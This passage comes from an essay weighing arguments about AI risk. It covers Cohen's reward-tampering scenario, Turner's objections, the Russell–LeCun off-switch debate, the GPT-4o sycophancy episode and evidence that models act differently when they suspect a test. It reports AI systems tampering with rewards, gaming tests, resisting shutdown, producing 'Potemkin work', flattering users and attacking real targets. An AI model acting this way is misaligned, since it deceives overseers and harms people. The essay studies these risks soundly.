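3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation that its makers intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward, which in practice means taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

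If the first four assumptions hold, the agent will run an experiment, perhaps by holding up a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will drop the idea that the box matters and try to maximise the number the camera records.

The last two assumptions make this a catastrophe. In an article for general readers in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would try to secure "a fortress around its camera". More energy could always help it protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* adds that this would leave no energy for growing food.

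The AI builds the fortress because of a tiny doubt about the camera, much as the paperclip AI recounts endlessly because of a tiny doubt about the count. But here no one has given the AI a foolish order. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. However good the measure is, it has to reach the AI through wires and cameras, which the AI could interfere with.

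Designers might try to teach the agent that the trick doesn't count by holding up misleading numbers themselves during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the agent could then conclude that its reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button, which fits the training record just as well. He is more hopeful that many such complications could make the camera explanation too unwieldy for the agent ever to consider, and would like researchers to test this.

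Cohen acknowledges that the assumptions don't hold for every system. "I get reward when I win at chess" is so much simpler than a theory about computers on planet Earth that a chess program would have no reason to test the latter. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. An agent that maximises only its next few rewards would give up too much reward by running many experiments. One that maximises reward over the next hour would have trouble taking over the world in time, though its designers would need to make sure that it couldn't tamper with the clock.

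The argument is most persuasive about why an agent would want to seize control of its reward, and least persuasive about whether it could. Much of the critics' disagreement is with the fifth assumption, that the agent could take over the world. Cohen also accepts that a weaker agent would have good reason to behave, because people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad.

Cohen argues that a wireheaded machine could be dangerous, even though the rats hurt nobody else and a robot that has set its own reward to the maximum seems to have nothing left to do. One of his interviewers objected that changing a line of code is far easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that a machine that only changed the code would expect people to notice and shut it down, ending its reward. To keep the reward high for ever, it would also have to stop them.

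Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion when they made their agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite the agents' code. In a simplified case where the code could only be replaced by a program that earned no reward, the best strategy for a reward maximiser with a delusion box was the same as for an agent built only to survive. The box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the agent exists, so the agent only has to protect its existence. Unlike a human drug user, it also stays alert, because it can fake the reward and leave its other inputs untouched.

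This answers the objection for a machine that values reward far into the future. It doesn't apply to a robot that cares only about the reward for the present shift, which has nothing to defend once the shift is over. A weak but far-sighted robot would also be unwise to start a fight it expected to lose. If a clumsy robot short-circuited its reward in full view, it would warn its makers before it did much harm.

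### Does training make a machine want reward?

All these agents maximise reward by definition, but a system trained with rewards needn't have reward as its goal. Alex Turner made this objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), and it counts against much of the earlier theory.

Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. In the same way, if people press a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can, they strengthen its habits of finding trash and picking it up. The AI may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but its training has not taught it to act in order to get the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button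 alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and turn the AI into something that no longer cared about trash.

Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He thought that trained agents might value reward weakly, as many people do, but that it would not be their main motive. His essay covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly and are often used to train language models.

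Turner is right that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't establish what a machine's goal is. But his argument is less reassuring about whether an AI would seek power. In a footnote, he quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who thought the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. The robot in the grid game avoided its user for the same reason, and an AI could have this motive without wanting reward.

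Cohen replies that some agents have to discover their goals as they go. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar video game to another can do well only if it treats something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could then interfere with that evidence. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

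Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on situations that have actually occurred, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate such situations and correct the system's behaviour before they arose. This is a reasonable prediction about future training methods, but it doesn't show that present ones produce reward optimizers. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, went further, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the dispute and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

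Turner later acknowledged that language models weaken his case. He had assumed that a system would form other habits before it had any concept of reward. But language models are trained on many texts about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

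Asking which motives training would favour doesn't settle the matter either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) considers a model that wants a high reward number in the log files. Training would not favour this model for editing the logs if the reward used by the training algorithm stayed the same. A competent model that wanted paperclips in the long run might do much better, because it would try to behave in whatever way got it deployed with plenty of influence. A model that gets high reward during training could therefore want the reward, want to do the task, or want something else.

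### Evidence from language models

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. The model could earn reward first by agreeing with a user's political views, then by flattery, and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, the researchers gave it access to what looked like the code that computed its reward, without having trained it to change that code.

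The model rewrote its reward in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as escalating through four levels. Models first exploit surface features such as length and flattery, then fabricate reasoning, then manipulate the evaluator, and finally alter the tests, tools or rewards themselves. Denison's experiment supports the idea that milder cheating can lead to tampering. But tampering was very rare even after training designed to encourage it, and Turner fairly cites this as evidence for his view.

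The low rate is less comforting for a long training run, because it measures what the model did before tampering had ever raised its reward. Over a million attempts, even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about a hundred cases, and if the edits raised the reward, training would make them more common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports experiments that trained models on four games, each with a deliberate flaw, one of which allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being instructed to.

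A model that has learned to exploit a loophole may not care about reward in Turner's sense. When a coding model writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem, it passes the test in an unintended way but leaves the reward mechanism alone. Its stated reasons are also hard to interpret. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may also be imitating what it has read about AIs, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. The same uncertainty applies to the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how they were being scored.

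Turner says that to prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, in many different contexts and after standard training, by acting on the reward signal itself. This test is clear but demanding. A model that chose reward a third of the time would not prove him wrong, but few developers would want to deploy it.

Researchers have since looked for reward-seeking that stops short of tampering. During training, several frontier models have reasoned explicitly, and unprompted, about what their grader rewards. This suggests that they consider the grader, but a model's written reasoning is a poor measure of how much this affects its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure the effect more directly by giving a model contrasting beliefs about what earns reward.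 If its behaviour changes to match the belief, it is probably acting on what it thinks the grader rewards. This is better evidence than the model's own explanation, though it can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking. It argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on reward, because other aims closely tied to what training selects for are at least about as plausible. It describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode (the task in hand). Such a model is much closer to the robot that cares only about its present shift than to the agent that builds a fortress round its camera.

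That makes such models safer, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes four ways they could still contribute to a catastrophe. One is that their motives might be unstable and give way to more ambitious ones. Another is "Potemkin work", in which models used for AI safety research try to do well only where people can easily check, and produce work that looks sound but isn't. This second danger is more plausible than Cohen's fortress because the models wouldn't have to overpower anyone.

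## Would testing and ordinary caution catch the error first?

Most critics of the catastrophe stories rely on checks to catch the error, so a model that works carefully only where people can check it would be a problem for them. Pinker objects that nobody would give an all-powerful machine control without testing it. His objection concerns the fourth link in the chain, whether people notice the error and correct it in time.

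Pinker's evidence is the history of safety. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He argues that this happened because people came to value life more highly, and because governments and engineers used accident statistics to choose many regulations, devices and design changes. He expects AI to develop in the same way, step by step, with tests before each release and constant adjustment afterwards. He objects that the prophets of doom write as if one morning "engineers will hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

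This describes how engineers behave much more accurately than the stories do. But the falling death rates show that societies are good at correcting errors they survive. Engineers could learn from a train crash because it killed a limited number of people, left wreckage to examine and left everyone else free to redesign the signals. Bostrom's "malignant" failures leave no chance to correct the error, so the record Pinker cites applies to AI only if a flawed objective would cause small accidents before it caused a very large one.

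Pinker says little about that. His advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer that is always on is "Don't build one". This is sound, but people can follow it only if they know that they are building such a computer.

### Brakes for a coffee robot

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot that fetches coffee.

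Suppose the robot's only reward is 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it just sets off, its expected reward is 0.99. If it can first press a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1, so it presses the button, without needing hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. The same is true for any chance of interruption above zero, as long as pressing the button carries no penalty.

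LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. He compared safeguards to brakes, which we put in cars because cars without them would kill people.

In this example, the brake could be a penalty of 100 for harming anyone. Pressing the button is then worth −99, and the robot leaves the person alone. But it could still secure its full reward by locking the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its switch. Zador similarly argued that a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant this to be reassuring, but Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

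LeCun's argument doesn't require designers to foresee the locked door. He accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that people must be able to change a machine's objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. Societies already use laws to adjust the incentives of people and companies. He thought machines should be easier to correct because engineers can edit their objectives directly. If someone found the door locked, they could add a rule about doors, and the robot would improve.

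This is essentially the process that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved would work, and like theirs, it requires that the robot leave people free to revise its objective. If a door keeps people out of the kitchen, they can fix that nuisance by Monday, but a door that keeps them away from the robot's controls is much worse because it also prevents the repair.

The two men also drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, because it corrects bad side effects when they emerge. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Both were right, because clever people do give flawed objectives to powerful systems and can also remove them later,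 at least when the system cannot resist the change.

Russell's example of fossil fuel companies is more worrying. He described them as profit maximisers that anticipated global warming five decades ago and outwitted the rest of the human race. People knew about the fault and still failed to correct it, because the companies were powerful enough to resist. LeCun regarded this as a problem of law and economics rather than AI. That is fair, but a company that profits from an AI's flawed objective may not want to change it, even if changing it is easy.

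By the end, LeCun had narrowed the disagreement to the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that cannot be modified and enough power to threaten everyone. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the two sides might also differ about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio added that the mistakes of weak agents stay local. A more powerful agent can exploit a flaw more easily and do more damage, which leaves people less time to react.

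As a last defence, LeCun proposed a second machine built solely to neutralise the first. He said it would win every time if it had similar computing power, but his only argument was that specialised machines are generally superior. Bengio observed that such a machine would be armed and could also have a misspecified objective.

### Passing the easy tests

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone lets it make important decisions. They argue that a system that interprets commands too literally or lacks common sense would fail those earlier tests.

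"AI as Normal Technology" gives evidence that people are cautious about using AI where mistakes could do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance premiums, most of which still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far engineers could expand each round of testing.

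The likelihood that testing would catch the error first is a very good argument against Pinker's dam controller. A machine that would flood a town to keep the water level steady would probably make an obvious mistake when tested on a garden pond, and nobody would then put it in charge of a dam. The argument is weaker against a machine that understands its instructions, because it may still have faults that easy tests don't reveal.

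The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complicated models. It also shows that a system can pass its tests and fail as soon as conditions change, even when it isn't following its instructions too literally.

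Even a perfectly representative test can miss rare failures. If testers run 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, a rate just below that limit would produce almost 150,000 failures. Leaving users to find these failures is reasonable when they are rude or mistaken answers, because users will soon complain, but much less so when a single failure would be a disaster. If the test conversations differ from the real ones in a way that matters, the testers can't put any such limit on the failure rate.

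### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a flawed reward passed the company's review.

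OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

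The update also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 15 per cent of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to about 0.65. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 15 per cent of the weight to users' ratings would look fine when tested separately but would reverse the ranking together.

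OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, so they were not looking for flattery.
- A small number of ordinary users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

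None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its guidelines for the model explicitly discouraged it. The company chose to trust good metrics over a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was particularly weak evidence because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. A test that relies on the same proxy as training can't show that the proxy is flawed, so this one would probably have shown a good result whether or not the model had become more useful. The expert testers, who weren't judging by those ratings, were the only ones to notice the problem.

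The correction was much faster than the review. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could tell from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is not quantitative.

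Both sides could reasonably cite this case. Pinker and LeCun could point out that a flawed objective caused only a modest accident, and that engineers withdrew the model within days and changed their procedures. Russell could point out that the company released the model after its own experts had noticed a problem, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody involved was reckless or stupid. They had written down what they wanted and tested for several things, but they trusted the wrong test.

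The case gives less support to critics who expect society as a whole to correct AI. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that feedback from markets and societies would constrain even a superintelligent system. Here, users' feedback helped cause the flattery before it helped expose it.

The error was also easy to reverse. OpenAI still had the old version, controlled the computers that ran the new one and could see complaints arriving. The model did nothing to prevent its replacement. The episode therefore supports the first step in the argument, that objectives differ from intentions even in careful companies, but not the idea that such errors persist despite people's attempts to fix them.

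### When the model suspects a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves roughly the same way afterwards. Nobody had to worry that GPT-4o was flattering users less during the review than it would after release. But Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise a test might appear harmless during the test and behave differently once people are using it.

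Models have become much better at recognising tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the rate of such awareness had risen from 1–2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. A year later the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

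These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Also, considering whether a situation is a test doesn't mean concluding that it is one or behaving differently. A thoughtful person in an artificial-looking situation might wonder the same thing and carry on as before.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. Anthropic examined the model's internal states as well as its words, and judged that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how those choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse, better or much the same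 if it had believed the situation was real.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When a line at the start stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 had recognised every test of this kind, testers would have underestimated its cheating nearly fivefold. The work is very tentative, by peralice's own account, and the comparison covers only one environment, but a change of this sort would make ordinary testing misleading. Hobbhahn also describes covert harmful behaviour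 increasing when researchers reduced a model's awareness of the test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real therefore seems to have been at least partly an excuse.

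Newer models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. Testers therefore have to ask whether a model that behaves well knew it was being tested. Bad behaviour is still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take it seriously even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

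None of this shows that current models are hiding dangerous goals. A model may behave better in tests because developers trained it most thoroughly on situations that look like tests. But the claim that a flawed machine would fail early, in some harmless setting, depends on the machine behaving the same way there as elsewhere, and at least one recent model apparently doesn't.

### Skipping the test

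Some developers barely test at all. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites what it describes as an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After the update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent sexual threats for hours. Its owners briefly took it down and then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it to check facts. The AI Futures Project concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most conservative users of AI, but that the most aggressive users determine how fast it spreads.

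This refutes the idea that nobody would release a powerful system without proper testing. It is weaker evidence that competition was to blame, since one careless company might have been careless even without rivals. In principle, though, competition discourages testing, because a company that spends an extra three months on it bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. UK AISI, which has no product to sell, responded to its July incident by pausing its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of the paused evaluations. This is what LeCun said people would do, but a company with rivals close behind might find it harder to pause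 for two months.

The testing argument also assumes that somebody decides when to trust a system with important work, but often nobody does. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Individual doctors opened a browser and typed in a treatment plan, without the validation a hospital would do before installing a sepsis tool.

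Pinker argued that even a power-hungry AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. But people could give it that control gradually, without meaning to. A doctor might overrule a chatbot's advice once in ten cases, then once in a hundred as the chatbot improved, and eventually stop reading the advice closely. Each step would be reasonable given the chatbot's record.

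That is a plausible account of how people could lose control, but the surveys don't show that they have. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Widespread use falls far short of dependence, although it means dependence could grow without any formal test.

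### What correction depends on

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A company can therefore fail at one stage and recover at another, as OpenAI did. For trial and correction to keep working as systems grow stronger, several things would have to remain true:

1. A flawed objective causes small accidents before it can cause a catastrophic one.
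2. Testers measure something other than the proxy that trained the system, and they can stop a release even when the other numbers look good.
3. The system behaves in tests much as it does in use, or testers can measure the difference.
4. People can see what the system is doing, and they can respond faster than serious harm develops.
5. The system doesn't interfere with its own correction, and people don't depend on it too heavily to withdraw it.

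OpenAI's accident was survivable and the model was easy to withdraw, but the tests relied too much on user approval, which had caused the problem. OpenAI has since tried to fix that, and other developers can do the same. Getting models to behave the same way in tests and in use looks harder, because the ability to recognise a test seems to come with general capability. Monitoring may be getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

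The time people need to respond also varies widely. OpenAI noticed the flattery in about three days and had removed it in about five. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not discover until August 2026 that a Claude model had entered a real outside system during a misconfigured test in January. Both responses would have been too slow to stop a system that could do irreversible harm within a day.

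But AI can speed up the search for errors, which gives some support to LeCun's idea of using machines to police machines. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, more than any human team could read. The scan found no other cases as serious. This capacity helps the people correcting errors, provided that the model reading the transcripts doesn't share the faults it is looking for.

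In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, because it spreads defences across society instead of relying on a single checkpoint. They are writing mainly about people who misuse AI, and they admit that earlier technologies caused a good deal of damage before defences caught up. But better-defended hospitals and power grids would also limit what a machine with a flawed objective could do, making people more likely to survive its first serious accident and learn from it.

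## Do language models that understand human values remove the problem?

The classic scenarios begin with programmers who must turn a human value into computer code. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used happiness to show how hard this was. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so programmers would have to define it using mathematical operators and the contents of a computer's memory, and nobody then knew how to start. Developers can now ask a language model in plain English how to make someone happy, and it won't suggest implanting electrodes in the person's brain.

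AI companies have begun to write objectives in this form. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, a long document in ordinary prose about how Claude should behave and which aims should take priority when they conflict. OpenAI publishes similar guidelines, the Model Spec. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of written principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers use those choices to train another model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the first model to score higher.

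A system with a written constitution is still trained on a numerical score. The text may express the intended objective quite well, but the score is a proxy for following the text, and a system can score highly without following it. In April 2025, OpenAI's written guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but training on users' ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter them.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett thinks that language models have solved much of what safety researchers used to call the problem. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes understanding human values from "value identification", which means producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. The two differ because a machine could understand people's values but lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model,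 gave mostly sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said.

Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answer as an adequate "human value function". He did not argue that this would make an AI care about the answer. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that Garfinkel had already asked a similar question: if people can train machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to specify either skill precisely, why should human preferences be different?

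Suppose the cleaning robot describes each of its plans to a language model and carries out only those the model approves. The model would reject a plan to turn to face the wall, paralyse people's faces into smiles, or blow up a house to move someone's mother away from the middle of it. This check would be real progress, because it would rule out most of the perverse instantiations in Bostrom's book.

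But the test becomes less safe as a robot tries more bad plans. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. It will almost certainly stop a robot that happens to think of a single bad plan. A robot that works through 1,000 bad plans looking for one that gets approval has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and with 5,000 plans the chance is over 99 per cent, even though the model judges each plan just as accurately.

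Barnett expected the objection that human-level judgement might not be good enough. He called a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building, which requires only the judgement of the person making the wish. He has a point about the essay, but an engineering standard has to depend on how hard the system searches for the judge's mistakes.

### Knowing and caring, again

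Yudkowsky replied to Barnett, as did Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into what the machine wants, not just what it knows. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't make building it any more likely. The comparison assumes what it is meant to show, because physics rules out perpetual motion and nothing comparable rules out a machine that cares about people.

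Soares argued that the hard part is finding a description of what is good that remains good when a superintelligence optimises for it, not answering ethical questions as well as a person does. He doubted that ordinary people could write down such a description directly either. Small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect on their values could grow into large differences in the result. Barnett asked him to name something that people could do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on data up to and including 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would propose having them work out what people would want on reflection. He said the test was only loosely connected to the ability in question. Most people would fail it too, so it can't do much to settle the disagreement.

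Bensinger gives a more useful explanation of why caring is harder than knowing, which is that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. Training corrects a model that is wrong about chemistry because its predictions fail, but a model with bad goals can be as good at chemistry as any other. One reader objected that developers choose what training punishes, so they can punish bad behaviour just as reliably. This is true of behaviour that developers can see and judge. But if a robot wants approval and happens to send accurate photographs throughout its training, developers have nothing to punish.

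The discussion also produced a better version of Barnett's argument, which he accepted as a fair summary. In this version, if human values are complicated, they are hard for a developer to instil, but a language model makes them simpler to specify because a short line of code can refer to all of them by asking the model what is good. A sceptic answered that an equally short line could ring a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. But unlike a person on the telephone, who would be slow and know nothing about the machine's plans, a language model could read every plan before the machine acted. That would help considerably with supervision, even if it left the machine's own goals unchanged.

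Barnett was right that developers can now get a good account of human values before a machine is too powerful to correct, but as his critics pointed out, having this account doesn't make the machine act on it. In UK AISI's replays, for instance, Claude Mythos 5 often made attacks that it classified as harmful when asked directly.

### What people claimed before 2020

Much of the dispute was about what MIRI's researchers had originally argued. Barnett thought they had changed their position after language models turned out to be good at ethics, and they thought he had misread them. Their earlier writing resolves much of this disagreement.

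Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, states that a system that can work out its makers' intentions need not act on them. He points out that people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is wrong. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that cognitive power alone doesn't prevent a result that nobody wanted. Bostrom's book makes the same point about a machine told to make people happy. These works don't support the common belief that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

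The texts, however, present specifying objectives as a major difficulty. Soares's paper calls it "difficult if not impossible" to specify by hand what a machine should value, assuming that human values are as complex and fragile as Yudkowsky thought. A research agenda by Taylor et al. (2016) names choosing the right objective function as one of two major technical obstacles. "Value Specification" is also a main heading in Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017) similarly explains that a machine can't learn what people want just from what they say, because people leave out whatever seems obvious, such as not wanting to eat gold.

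In a 2017 talk at Google, transcribed as *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and gave two reasons for the flood. The objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about, and the broom kept fetching water to make itself slightly more certain that the cauldron was full. Soares said "the serious question" was how to make sure people had specified the right objectives and how to limit the damage if they hadn't.

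But in the same talk he said the most important part of the problem was being able to look inside a system and confirm that its internal goals match the ones people selected for. His example was evolution, which selected people strictly for passing on their genes but left them valuing love, good food and beauty for their own sake. Soares was therefore already making MIRI's argument before GPT-4 appeared: he expected a machine trained in a similar way to have a goal that matched the intended one during training and diverged once the machine had more options.

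Language models have largely removed one of the worries in Soares's 2015 paper. The paper proposes that machines learn values from labelled examples, and asks how such a machine would discover what the examples had left out. A machine shown happy people might spend a week asking its programmers about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and not ask whether the happy-looking things need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. Any current language model can tell that brains matter more than wind patterns. Soares also wrote that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the information, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that information in exactly the right way.

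The order in which AI abilities developed surprised MIRI most. In 2010 somebody remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said" (both quoted by Barnett). Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science. MIRI did claim that specifying values was hard. It turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, and they should have said so more readily. They had also claimed, years earlier, that the harder job would come after values were specified.

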